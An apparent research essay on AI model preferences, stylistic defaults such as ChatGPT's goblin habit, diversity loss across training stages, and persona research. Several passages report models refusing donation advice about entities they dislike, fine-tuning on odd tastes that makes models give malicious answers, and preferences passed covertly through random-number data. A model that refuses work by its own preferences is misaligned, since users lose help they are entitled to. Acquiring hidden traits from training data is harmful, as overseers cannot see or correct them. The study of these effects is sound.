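The best-fitting penalties accounted for 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. This may overstate how much the models weighed the penalties, because some deferred almost every time in certain conditions, and a very low penalty for deferring easily fits that behavior. Including the model's own probability estimate in the prompt raised consistency to between 85% and 100%, but it also changed the models' apparent preferences, since they deferred less, as if the penalty for deferring had risen.

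Watching the models choose revealed their preferences better than asking about them. The costs they reported accounted for only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Telling them which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. A taste for quiet endings could be more or less stable than the preferences behind these medical decisions, but the results suggest that a model's description of its own taste is poor evidence of what it will choose.

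#### Advice, refusals and effort

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 entities that a user might donate to. Rankings built from pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings that the models gave directly. The donation advice that the models gave in separate conversations also closely matched their preferences (0.94 to 0.98).

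That match is limited evidence, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The refusals are more informative. All five models more often refused to give donation advice when it involved entities they ranked low, although nobody had asked them to act on their preferences. Slama and colleagues revised the study to use simulated users whose priorities matched or conflicted with the model's preferences, and the overall findings were the same.

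The models' preferences had little effect on how well they worked. When told that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, and one of these rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. A third did worse for entities it preferred, and the other two showed no clear effect. No effect appeared on harder tasks that required tools, but there were too few trials to detect a small one.

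*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested effort more directly. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals or adopting policies. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of further choices. Some of the preferences were troubling. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, which describes the same research, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

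Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the entry written with it |
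|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea for the best possible work | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes had no detectable effect, even when the differences in ranking were bigger or the models could reason before they wrote essays. The plea for good work did raise quality, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could notice. But the plea is an instruction, and it may have worked just by telling the models what kind of text to produce, since it also made essays, abstracts and reports longer. The result for harmful outcomes is a better comparison because it shows that a promised consequence can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this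 effect probably comes from training too.

One reader of the forum post pointed out that it is hard to make a model treat lives as at stake in an essay contest while keeping the task realistic. A model that did not take the promise seriously would have no reason to try harder. The objection applies less well to the harmful outcomes, which were presented in a similar way and did change the writing.

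Economic games show a related mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that took preferences fitted to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects of preferences on performance. Training for helpfulness may overwhelm the preferences, much as a good lawyer works equally hard for clients she dislikes. The comparison fits the refusals fairly well, since the lawyer might also turn down a case but would do it properly once she took it. Alternatively, the rankings may be associations from the training text that appear when a model is asked directly but have little influence on its other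 behavior. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by measuring the same preferences in versions of a model with more and less helpfulness training.

A taste in writing might behave differently from a preference about lives or donations, because it concerns the work itself rather than a reward for doing it. Wang and colleagues' models already answered the questions they chose. Researchers could assign those models both the questions they chose and the ones they rejected, then have blind judges compare the answers with those of models that had the opposite preferences. If models wrote better answers to the questions they preferred, after accounting for each model's ability in each subject, their choices would predict the quality of their work as well as their later choices.

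## Which stage of training a default comes from

For several years, researchers have mostly blamed post-training for the sameness of chatbots' answers. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human ratings left a model's answers less varied than fine-tuning on examples did. In 2025, West and Potts found that base models beat post-trained ones at tasks that call for unpredictable answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) still traces the problem to post-training. Fortier and colleagues think instead that base models already have the tendency and post-training only brings it out.

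The dispute matters for any claim about a model's character. A default from pretraining reflects what people have written, and many models will share it, whereas a default from a reward reflects a decision that one developer made, perhaps unintentionally.

### How a reward spread goblins

The best-documented default caused by post-training is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures.

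Most of them came from one optional setting. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful, enthusiastic about science and quick to undercut pretension. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of the two rates is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

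A response from the Nerdy personality therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response from elsewhere in ChatGPT.

A prompt that asks for playful language could explain some of this on its own. To look for a cause in training, the company compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets, while a reward unaffected by creature words would do so in about half. The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward could have favored playfulness rather than the creature words themselves.

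Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. We would expect this if training had raised the model's raw score for creature words by the same amount in every context, because adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its odds by the same factor everywhere. The proportional rise also suggests that the 78-fold gap between the two rates existed before this training, probably because of the prompt.

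Reuse of the model's own outputs then reinforced the habit. Developers often take answers that a model generated during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is little evidence about training, since removing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against creatures to the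 prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the data.

This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would settle the matter. Something else in training could have made creatures more common both with and without the prompt. But the reward, the rise during training and the contaminated data all support the company's explanation, and outside researchers rarely get to see any of them.

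### Rivers before any reward

Fortier and colleagues used Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two model families whose developers publish a copy from each stage of post-training, and asked each copy the 100 open-ended questions from the Artificial Hivemind project. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after fine-tuning on examples, and was between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end of post-training. Nearly the same questions drew the most uniform answers early on and later.

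These figures support the claim better for OLMo than for Tülu. The two Tülu models scored 0.71 and 0.73 after fine-tuning, close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas. They rose to 0.80 and 0.82 only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The OLMo models had already reached 0.79 and 0.81 before DPO.

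A second experiment tested what fine-tuning can teach by training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the images that models usually produce for those topics. The model then wrote 100 metaphors for each of the five. Although it had learned only a format, one image was now clearly the most common for most topics, such as a river for time.

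Next, the team added one extra metaphor for each topic to the training data. One version used the model's favorite image, and another used food, comparing time to a sandwich and nostalgia to a cupcake. The table shows how often the favorite image appeared when the team retrained all of the model's weights.

| Topic | Favorite image | Format only | Favorite planted once | Food planted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
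| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

One example was usually enough to strengthen a habit the model already had. But the food images never appeared, even though the test used the same request as the training example and training went over the data about 14 times. In the main version of the experiment, which adjusted only a small set of added weights, the team also planted images that the model used less often. The sixth most common image for each topic appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers after training.

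Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it, and that more varied examples might therefore not fix it. The last column of the table is more encouraging. The food metaphors did not become common, but the favorite image became less common in every topic, and its share for nostalgia fell by more than half. In the main version, the average share fell less, from 39% to 32%.

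The team's follow-up also limits the conclusion, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data. Seven copies are about 0.7% of a dataset this small. Commercial datasets can hold millions of examples, and in a set of 2.3 million the same share would be about 16,000 copies. Nobody knows whether the share or the number of copies determines whether a model learns a metaphor.

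### What base models already contain

If fine-tuning only reveals a habit, the habit should be visible in a base model. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions were varied and messy, and included a rubber band and a worm. When the team put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

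Answers on other topics converged less. Each model had a different most common image for nostalgia, which appeared in between 16% and 31% of its answers. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, though in some cases only a fifth of the answers did so.

These results show that post-training isn't necessary for a model to repeat itself, but they are weaker evidence that the repetition comes from what people wrote. Recent web text includes a great deal of chatbot output, and "Sure! Happy to help." is the kind of phrase that would lead a model to imitate it. Fortier and colleagues similarly suspect that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining included more text in the style of instructions and answers. Repeating the test on a base model trained only on text from before 2022 would separate the effect of human writing from that of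 chatbot output. Frequency in the pretraining text is not the whole explanation either, since in a preliminary check it did not predict on its own which answers would dominate.

A base model also seems to hold several defaults at once, and which one appears depends on the context. When the team introduced the time metaphor with three clichés, such as love as a drug, 82% of the completions compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. With three less conventional examples, the share of rivers fell to 27%, and 71% of the completions used other images, 26 in all.

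Post-training may do some of this selecting. The base version of OLMo 3 7B favored thieves, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its three post-trained versions are all rivers. After the format training, Llama's most common image for language changed from a bridge to a map, and for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph. The evidence is thin, because the OLMo samples are single answers and the base models saw different prompts from the trained ones. If it holds up, it helps explain why models from many companies agree on the river. Pretraining would supply two strong candidates, and post-training would select the same one in nearly every model.

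### How much variety each stage removes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three versions of OLMo 3 that start from the same base model. The Think version learns to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains further on a broader mix of sources. RL-Zero skips the examples and goes straight to reinforcement learning. The paper measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks including summaries, mathematics and stories.

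| Version | Change at fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

Percentages are shares of the base model's variety unless stated otherwise. Fine-tuning removed more variety than any other stage in both of the first two versions, which agrees with Fortier and colleagues. But it removed far more when all the examples came from two models, and the broader mix in the Instruct version restored a median of 40% of what the Think model had lost. If fine-tuning only exposed a narrowness that was already there, changing the examples shouldn't restore so much. Skobelev and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, and they also attribute the difference to the model and the dataset.

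RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. It was rewarded mostly for things like correct answers and working code, not for a style of storytelling. Its stories kept all of the base model's variety, but a language model acting as judge rated them no better than the base model's. The same judge chose the Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they had lost 63% of the variety. Some of the variety lost on other tasks consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers to one set of programming problems, 38% of the drop in variety remained.

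The size of the effect differs between model families. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked models 790 factual questions ten times each and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers meant the same thing. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% after post-training. For other post-trained models it was much lower, at 5.5% for a small Llama model and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

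Post-training also changes which subjects come up. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) used 64 wordings to ask base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change. Renewable energy became much more common after post-training, while new economic systems, social and political change, and nuclear power became less common. The odds of mentioning renewables were about 45 times higher in the larger post-trained models than in the smaller base models. If a smaller base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, a larger post-trained model would mention them in about 92%. Model size explains part of this difference, and answer length may explain another part, because the post-trained models gave more concise answers with less room for a second idea. When Peter and colleagues asked about poverty and homelessness, universal basic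 income became more common after post-training and landlord reform less common. Developers probably didn't train models against landlord reform on purpose, so this shift seems to be an unintended effect, more like the goblin example than the river example.

### Raters' liking for the familiar

A reward can narrow a model's answers even if it has no favorite words. Zhang and colleagues use the term typicality bias for raters' lean towards familiar wording. They cite psychological research that might explain it, including evidence that people judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They write the reward that raters give to an answer y to a prompt x as

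r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model assigns to it, ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, and α is again the weight that raters give to typical wording.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. The α term in r produces the exponent γ = 1 + α/β, which sharpens the odds.

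From their 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, the team estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of being preferred rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to its rival went from one standard deviation below average to one above. In a second test, using pairs from four preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than its rival in about 52% to 62% of cases. This is a modest tendency, and the ratings in one of the datasets came from GPT-4 instead of people.

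The bias seems real, but its effect in training could be much smaller than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of T tokens, the matching exponent is 1 + α/(βT). Suppose α = 0.57, β = 0.1, and the model initially chooses a river as its metaphor 45% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 25%. Without the length correction, the exponent is 6.7 and training raises the river's share to 92%. With the correction, 20-token answers have an exponent of about 1.29, and the river's share rises only to 48%. A smaller penalty β would strengthen the effect, and raters might respond more strongly to familiarity in a one-line metaphor than in a long answer. But the measured bias doesn't by itself show that raters caused most of the collapse.

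Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias because, as Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also reproduce their taste for the conventional. The same thing happens with images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on reward models pushed an image generator into a narrow range of styles.

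#### Asking for the probabilities

The team's remedy is a prompting method called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The idea is that even a model that always gives its most typical reply will now give its most typical list, which should resemble the range of jokes in its pretraining data. The table shows average variety scores across the models tested, where 0 would mean that all the answers have the same meaning.

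| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for 59% to 89% of the improvement, depending on the task, and the probabilities add less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about the same as, or worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could give.

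Verbalized sampling shows that much of the lost variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues followed the 70B version of Tülu 3 through its training. When they asked for one answer at a time, the model's variety score fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 15, two thirds of the original level. This result is consistent with a bias among raters, but also with almost any other cause that made some answers less likely without eliminating them.

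Mozo Quesada and colleagues applied the same idea to character names. They had 20 models write stories with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with a probability for each. This cut repetition by 89%. Keeping a running count of names and steering away from the common ones brought the reduction to 95%, and the chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Giving the models a list of banned names worked much less well, because the models then overused other names.

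### Lighthouses that almost nobody wrote about

Typicality bias explains how a common answer becomes more common, but it has trouble explaining defaults that were rare to begin with. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories they collected, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, a keeper in 48.1% and someone called Elias in 26.5%.

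"Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 recent novels by human writers. OLMo 3 is the only one of the four models with public training data, and the web text used to pretrain it contains the word about as rarely as the novels do. Even in OLMo's post-training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage, from 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

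That rise suggests, but doesn't show, that preference training taught the model to write about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, the pairs wouldn't train the model to favor them. They also counted words in the training data at each stage, not in the model's output. Since OLMo's developers publish the intermediate versions, someone could generate a thousand stories with each one and see at which stage lighthouse keepers appear.

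Hamilton and Mimno suspect that so few examples matter so much because training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, and the lighthouse keeper is among the safe options left. The wording of the request could have a similar effect. Many of the stories in the data are fan fiction about particular shows and games, which a bare "Write a story" doesn't call for. If only a tenth of the stories suited a bare request, and that tenth included all of the lighthouse stories, they would make up 39% of the relevant examples. A default can therefore be rare in the data overall and still be the most likely reply to one vague prompt.

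### Whether goblins and rivers conflict

Read strictly, the two findings conflict. Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies convergence without introducing it, but goblins were surely not prominent in ChatGPT's answers before training rewarded them. However, the two cases differ in how training pushed the model and how much the model had to change.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the reward favors some of them, so a habit has to appear at least occasionally, though not often, before the reward can strengthen it. Suppose that a goblin appears in one answer in a thousand, that the reward adds 0.5 to any answer with a goblin, and that β is 0.1. After full training, the odds of a goblin would be e^5, or about 148, times as high, and goblins would appear in roughly 13% of answers. The Nerdy prompt made the habit easier to strengthen because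 it already invited odd metaphors. The sandwich, by contrast, did not appear in the model's answers before training, and a single example had to compete with the river, which was already well established.

Repetition matters in both cases. Five to seven copies instilled the sandwich habit, and GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. A reward can make a rare habit frequent, which a few examples can't do. When developers reuse the outputs as training data, the next model is trained on repeated examples of the habit. No one has yet tested this sequence in a controlled experiment. Researchers could give a small reward for food metaphors to a model that occasionally produces them, then fine-tune a fresh base model on its answers.

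Post-training removed a punctuation habit from Meta's Llama models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by 12 models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per thousand words, and Meta's post-trained Llama models used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.62, compared with an average of 3.23 in eight published human essays. The base-model figure comes from only ten samples, and the rate in GPT-4.1's own base model is unknown, so we can't tell how much its post-training added. Still, developers who start with similar web text end up with models that use em dashes at very different rates.

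Pretraining therefore seems to determine which defaults are easy to bring out, and post-training which of them users see. Pretraining made the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief so strong that almost any assistant would use one or the other. It did little more than make it possible for a model to bring up goblins. The claim that the cause is already in the base model therefore explains old metaphors well but new tics poorly.

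### What a known cause implies for character

A model's default can be its own disposition even when the cause is known, as with human tastes. OpenAI's models learned a disposition to mention goblins. They did so when no prompt asked for it, and the habit persisted into a later model and extended to other creatures, including raccoons, ogres and pigeons. But the training reward would have produced the goblins whether or not the model preferred them to other images, so they are poor evidence of such a preference.

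Whether the goblin references belong to a character depends on what else spread with them. Training rewarded a whole personality, with enthusiasm for science, a dislike of pretension and a taste for play. If those traits also grew stronger in ordinary conversations as the goblin references became more common, the references were part of a broader change, and someone who noticed them could have predicted the other traits. If only the creature words spread, they were a tic, and a reader could learn from them only that the model had once had a Nerdy setting.

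OpenAI reports how often the words appeared but not whether the other traits changed with them. The company could check by scoring the same training outputs for humor and enthusiasm, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Its fix offers another test, because if later models stop mentioning goblins but remain just as playful, the two traits were never closely connected.

The river is even less useful for telling what any one model is like. Several base models lean towards it or towards the thief before their developers have given them any personality, so it can't distinguish Claude from ChatGPT. A default that comes from one developer's post-training could at least distinguish them. The developer can also remove such a default by changing a reward and filtering some data, which makes it possible to check whether anything else about the model changes with it.

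## Whether taste and character change together

Researchers can also run this check in reverse by training a new taste into a model and measuring what else changes. If style is part of character, changing one should change the other.

### Training on unpopular tastes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Anders Woodruff, a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, then noticed that models that had become misaligned through training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating also tended to favor art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike.

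Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether changing a model's taste could also make it misaligned. Claude 4 Sonnet generated the training data, which consisted of questions about taste and an assistant's short answers. The questions covered visual art, music, colors, architecture and atmosphere (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). In two examples, the assistant likes out-of-tune recorder solos and Soviet-era housing blocks. None of the answers was harmful. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9% of the time to the open-ended questions from the original emergent misalignment research.

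Woodruff also trained the model on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, and this caused much less misalignment. Tan and colleagues report that popular tastes caused none. Four more datasets had longer answers and varied how popular the taste was and how strongly it was expressed. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B, so they do not depend on one company's model.

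Having opinions is therefore not enough to cause the effect. But Woodruff seems to have drawn some of the unpopular tastes from models that were already misaligned, so the data may include tastes specifically associated with malice. Training on equally unpopular tastes that misaligned models do not share would test whether unpopularity alone causes the effect.

### Why a taste in music could affect other answers

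The usual explanation is that the model learns to imitate a type of speaker. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how models can act like different personas depending on what they were trained on. Someone who praises out-of-tune recorders may be a harmless eccentric or may enjoy annoying people. If training makes the second type of speaker more likely, it also makes that speaker's opinions on other subjects more likely.

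Weak evidence about the speaker could add up quickly. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability that the speaker is a provocateur, and each unpopular answer is 5% more likely to come from a provocateur than from an eccentric. If the answers count as independent evidence, the probability rises to 57% after 100 answers and to over 99% after 200. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but the example shows how harmless statements could have a large combined effect.

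In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found that a pattern associated with a toxic persona strongly controls the misalignment, which supports this explanation. The same comparison on models trained on unpopular tastes would test the explanation more directly.

A reader of Woodruff's post suggested also testing an assistant that states its tastes sheepishly. Someone who names an uncool band with a smirk may be trying to provoke, while someone who seems embarrassed probably just likes the band. If the model learns a type of speaker, the sheepish version should cause less misalignment.

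Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think this kind of training breaks up the model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent bad one. They asked each trained model "Who are you?" 100 times, and most of the models gave many different answers, often without naming their real developer. Training on unpopular tastes raised GPT-4.1's average score on four misalignment tests from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on 2,000 ordinary examples, such as general knowledge questions, lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, so the first training does not seem to have given the model a deeply rooted new character.

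Another possible explanation is that any unusual training data could weaken a model's safeguards, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers. Training on harmless answers about excrement, an idea from the forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, gave 4.52%. The measured rate for identical answers could range from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and cutoff, so differences between experiments may not mean much.

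Strangeness alone probably doesn't explain the misalignment. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* kept the theme of excrement but rewrote the answers in the language of spiritual traditions that see the self and the world as one. The rewritten answers were still strange, but they caused notably less misalignment. This suggests that how something is said matters as well as what it is about, as the persona explanation predicts.

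### Keeping the taste without the malice

Tan and colleagues used a method called inoculation prompting to separate taste from character. They put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example, then removed it before testing the model. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on unpopular tastes, but the model kept the tastes.

They measured taste with eight choices between a popular and an unpopular option, such as *The Godfather* versus *Sharknado*, or the smell of roses versus the smell of sewage. They varied the wording and the order of the options. The inoculated models still chose the unpopular options much more often than usual, even without the system prompt.

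Tan and colleagues think that training on the examples without a prompt makes a model treat the tastes as signs of malice and shift its general behavior to match. In their view, the prompt already accounts for the malice, so training pushes the model less to change its behavior elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that any unusual prompt would tie the new behavior to that prompt. But in similar experiments with insecure code, prompts that described the behavior prevented misalignment and irrelevant prompts did not. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the aesthetic data.

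The result weakens the case for inferring a model's character from its taste. Two models could make the same odd choices, and only one might be misaligned, depending on a sentence in training that users never see.

### Finding and testing a direction

The link between style and character can also be studied inside a model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a trait, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

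direction = average with the trait − average without the trait.

Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 5, 1) with the trait and (2, 1, 1) without it. The direction would be (0, 4, 0), because only the second number changes with the trait. Researchers can measure how far a new response lies along this direction, but that only shows a correlation. To test for an effect on behavior, they use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. They then check whether the trait becomes stronger or weaker. A random direction of the same size makes a good control, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

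In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method to find "persona vectors", directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They prompted one model to produce both kinds of response and used a judge to filter the responses before comparing the averages (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026). Researchers can use the resulting vectors to predict a model's behavior as well as change it.

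*The Assistant Axis* applies the method to whole personas. The team had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard, and averaged their activations for each role. The axis is the difference between the average activations for the models' usual assistant persona and the average across roles.

Both style and conduct change along this axis. "Poetic" was among the traits least similar to Gemma's usual persona, while "calm" and "methodical" were among the most similar. With strong steering away from the assistant, Llama wrote in the same mystical voice as Gemma, whereas Qwen more often invented a human life for itself. Steering towards the assistant made all three models less likely to go along with prompts to play harmful characters.

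The connection is only moderate. When the team gave a model a role and then made a harmful request, the model's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers, which accounts for at most about 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A model that departs from the assistant's usual voice is therefore more likely to behave badly, but the departure doesn't show which persona has replaced the assistant.

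Part of the connection between taste and character probably comes from human writing, where such traits often occur together. Steering base models towards the assistant persona made them write more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose.

The axis could also help explain the contemplative essays that models write when given a free choice. The assistant is calm, and in Qwen also "pensive", so the essays could express its usual character. But poetic traits lie far from the assistant in Gemma, and requests for a particular authorial voice tended to move models away from it, so the essays could also depart from that character. Researchers could find out by measuring the models' position on the axis as they write.

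### Whether preferences change with the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents preference itself. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and scored each task based on the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights form the direction. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

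To test the direction, the team added it to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations for the words of the other. At the strongest setting shown, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time with the signs reversed. A random direction had no effect.

Next, the team prompted Gemma to take on an evil persona and compared its responses to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the score for the harmful version minus the score for the harmless one. The text encoder is a separate model that represents the content of the conversation.

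| Persona | Score from Gemma's activations | Score from the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

Only the score from Gemma's activations changed sign. The direction therefore seems to reflect what the current persona favors, not just which words appear in the conversation.

The personas share some of this machinery. The evil persona's task scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That is better than assuming the evil persona has the same preferences as the assistant, though it explains only about 6% of the variation. The results were weaker outside Gemma. Steering did not have the same effect on Qwen, and when the team fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe barely predicted its preferences.

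A model's choices in a forced-choice test may therefore belong to whichever persona is active, so comparing personas could help classify a default. We would learn little about either persona from the river metaphor if it appeared equally often in the assistant's writing and the evil persona's, but it would be a better candidate for part of the assistant's character if it disappeared when the preferences changed.

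### Passing on a fondness through numbers

A model can also acquire a taste from data that never mentions it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt that tells it to love an animal, such as the owl, and then continues lists of random numbers. Researchers filter the lists and use them to train a "student" that starts as a copy of the same model. The student names the teacher's favorite animal more often than a control student trained on lists from a model with no such prompt.

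In a version by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal about 10% of the time before training on the numbers and 25% afterwards. Van der Weijden and colleagues found bigger effects for some politicians. The Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students became less likely to name some other targets, including elephants and dogs, and the effect was almost absent in a Mistral model.

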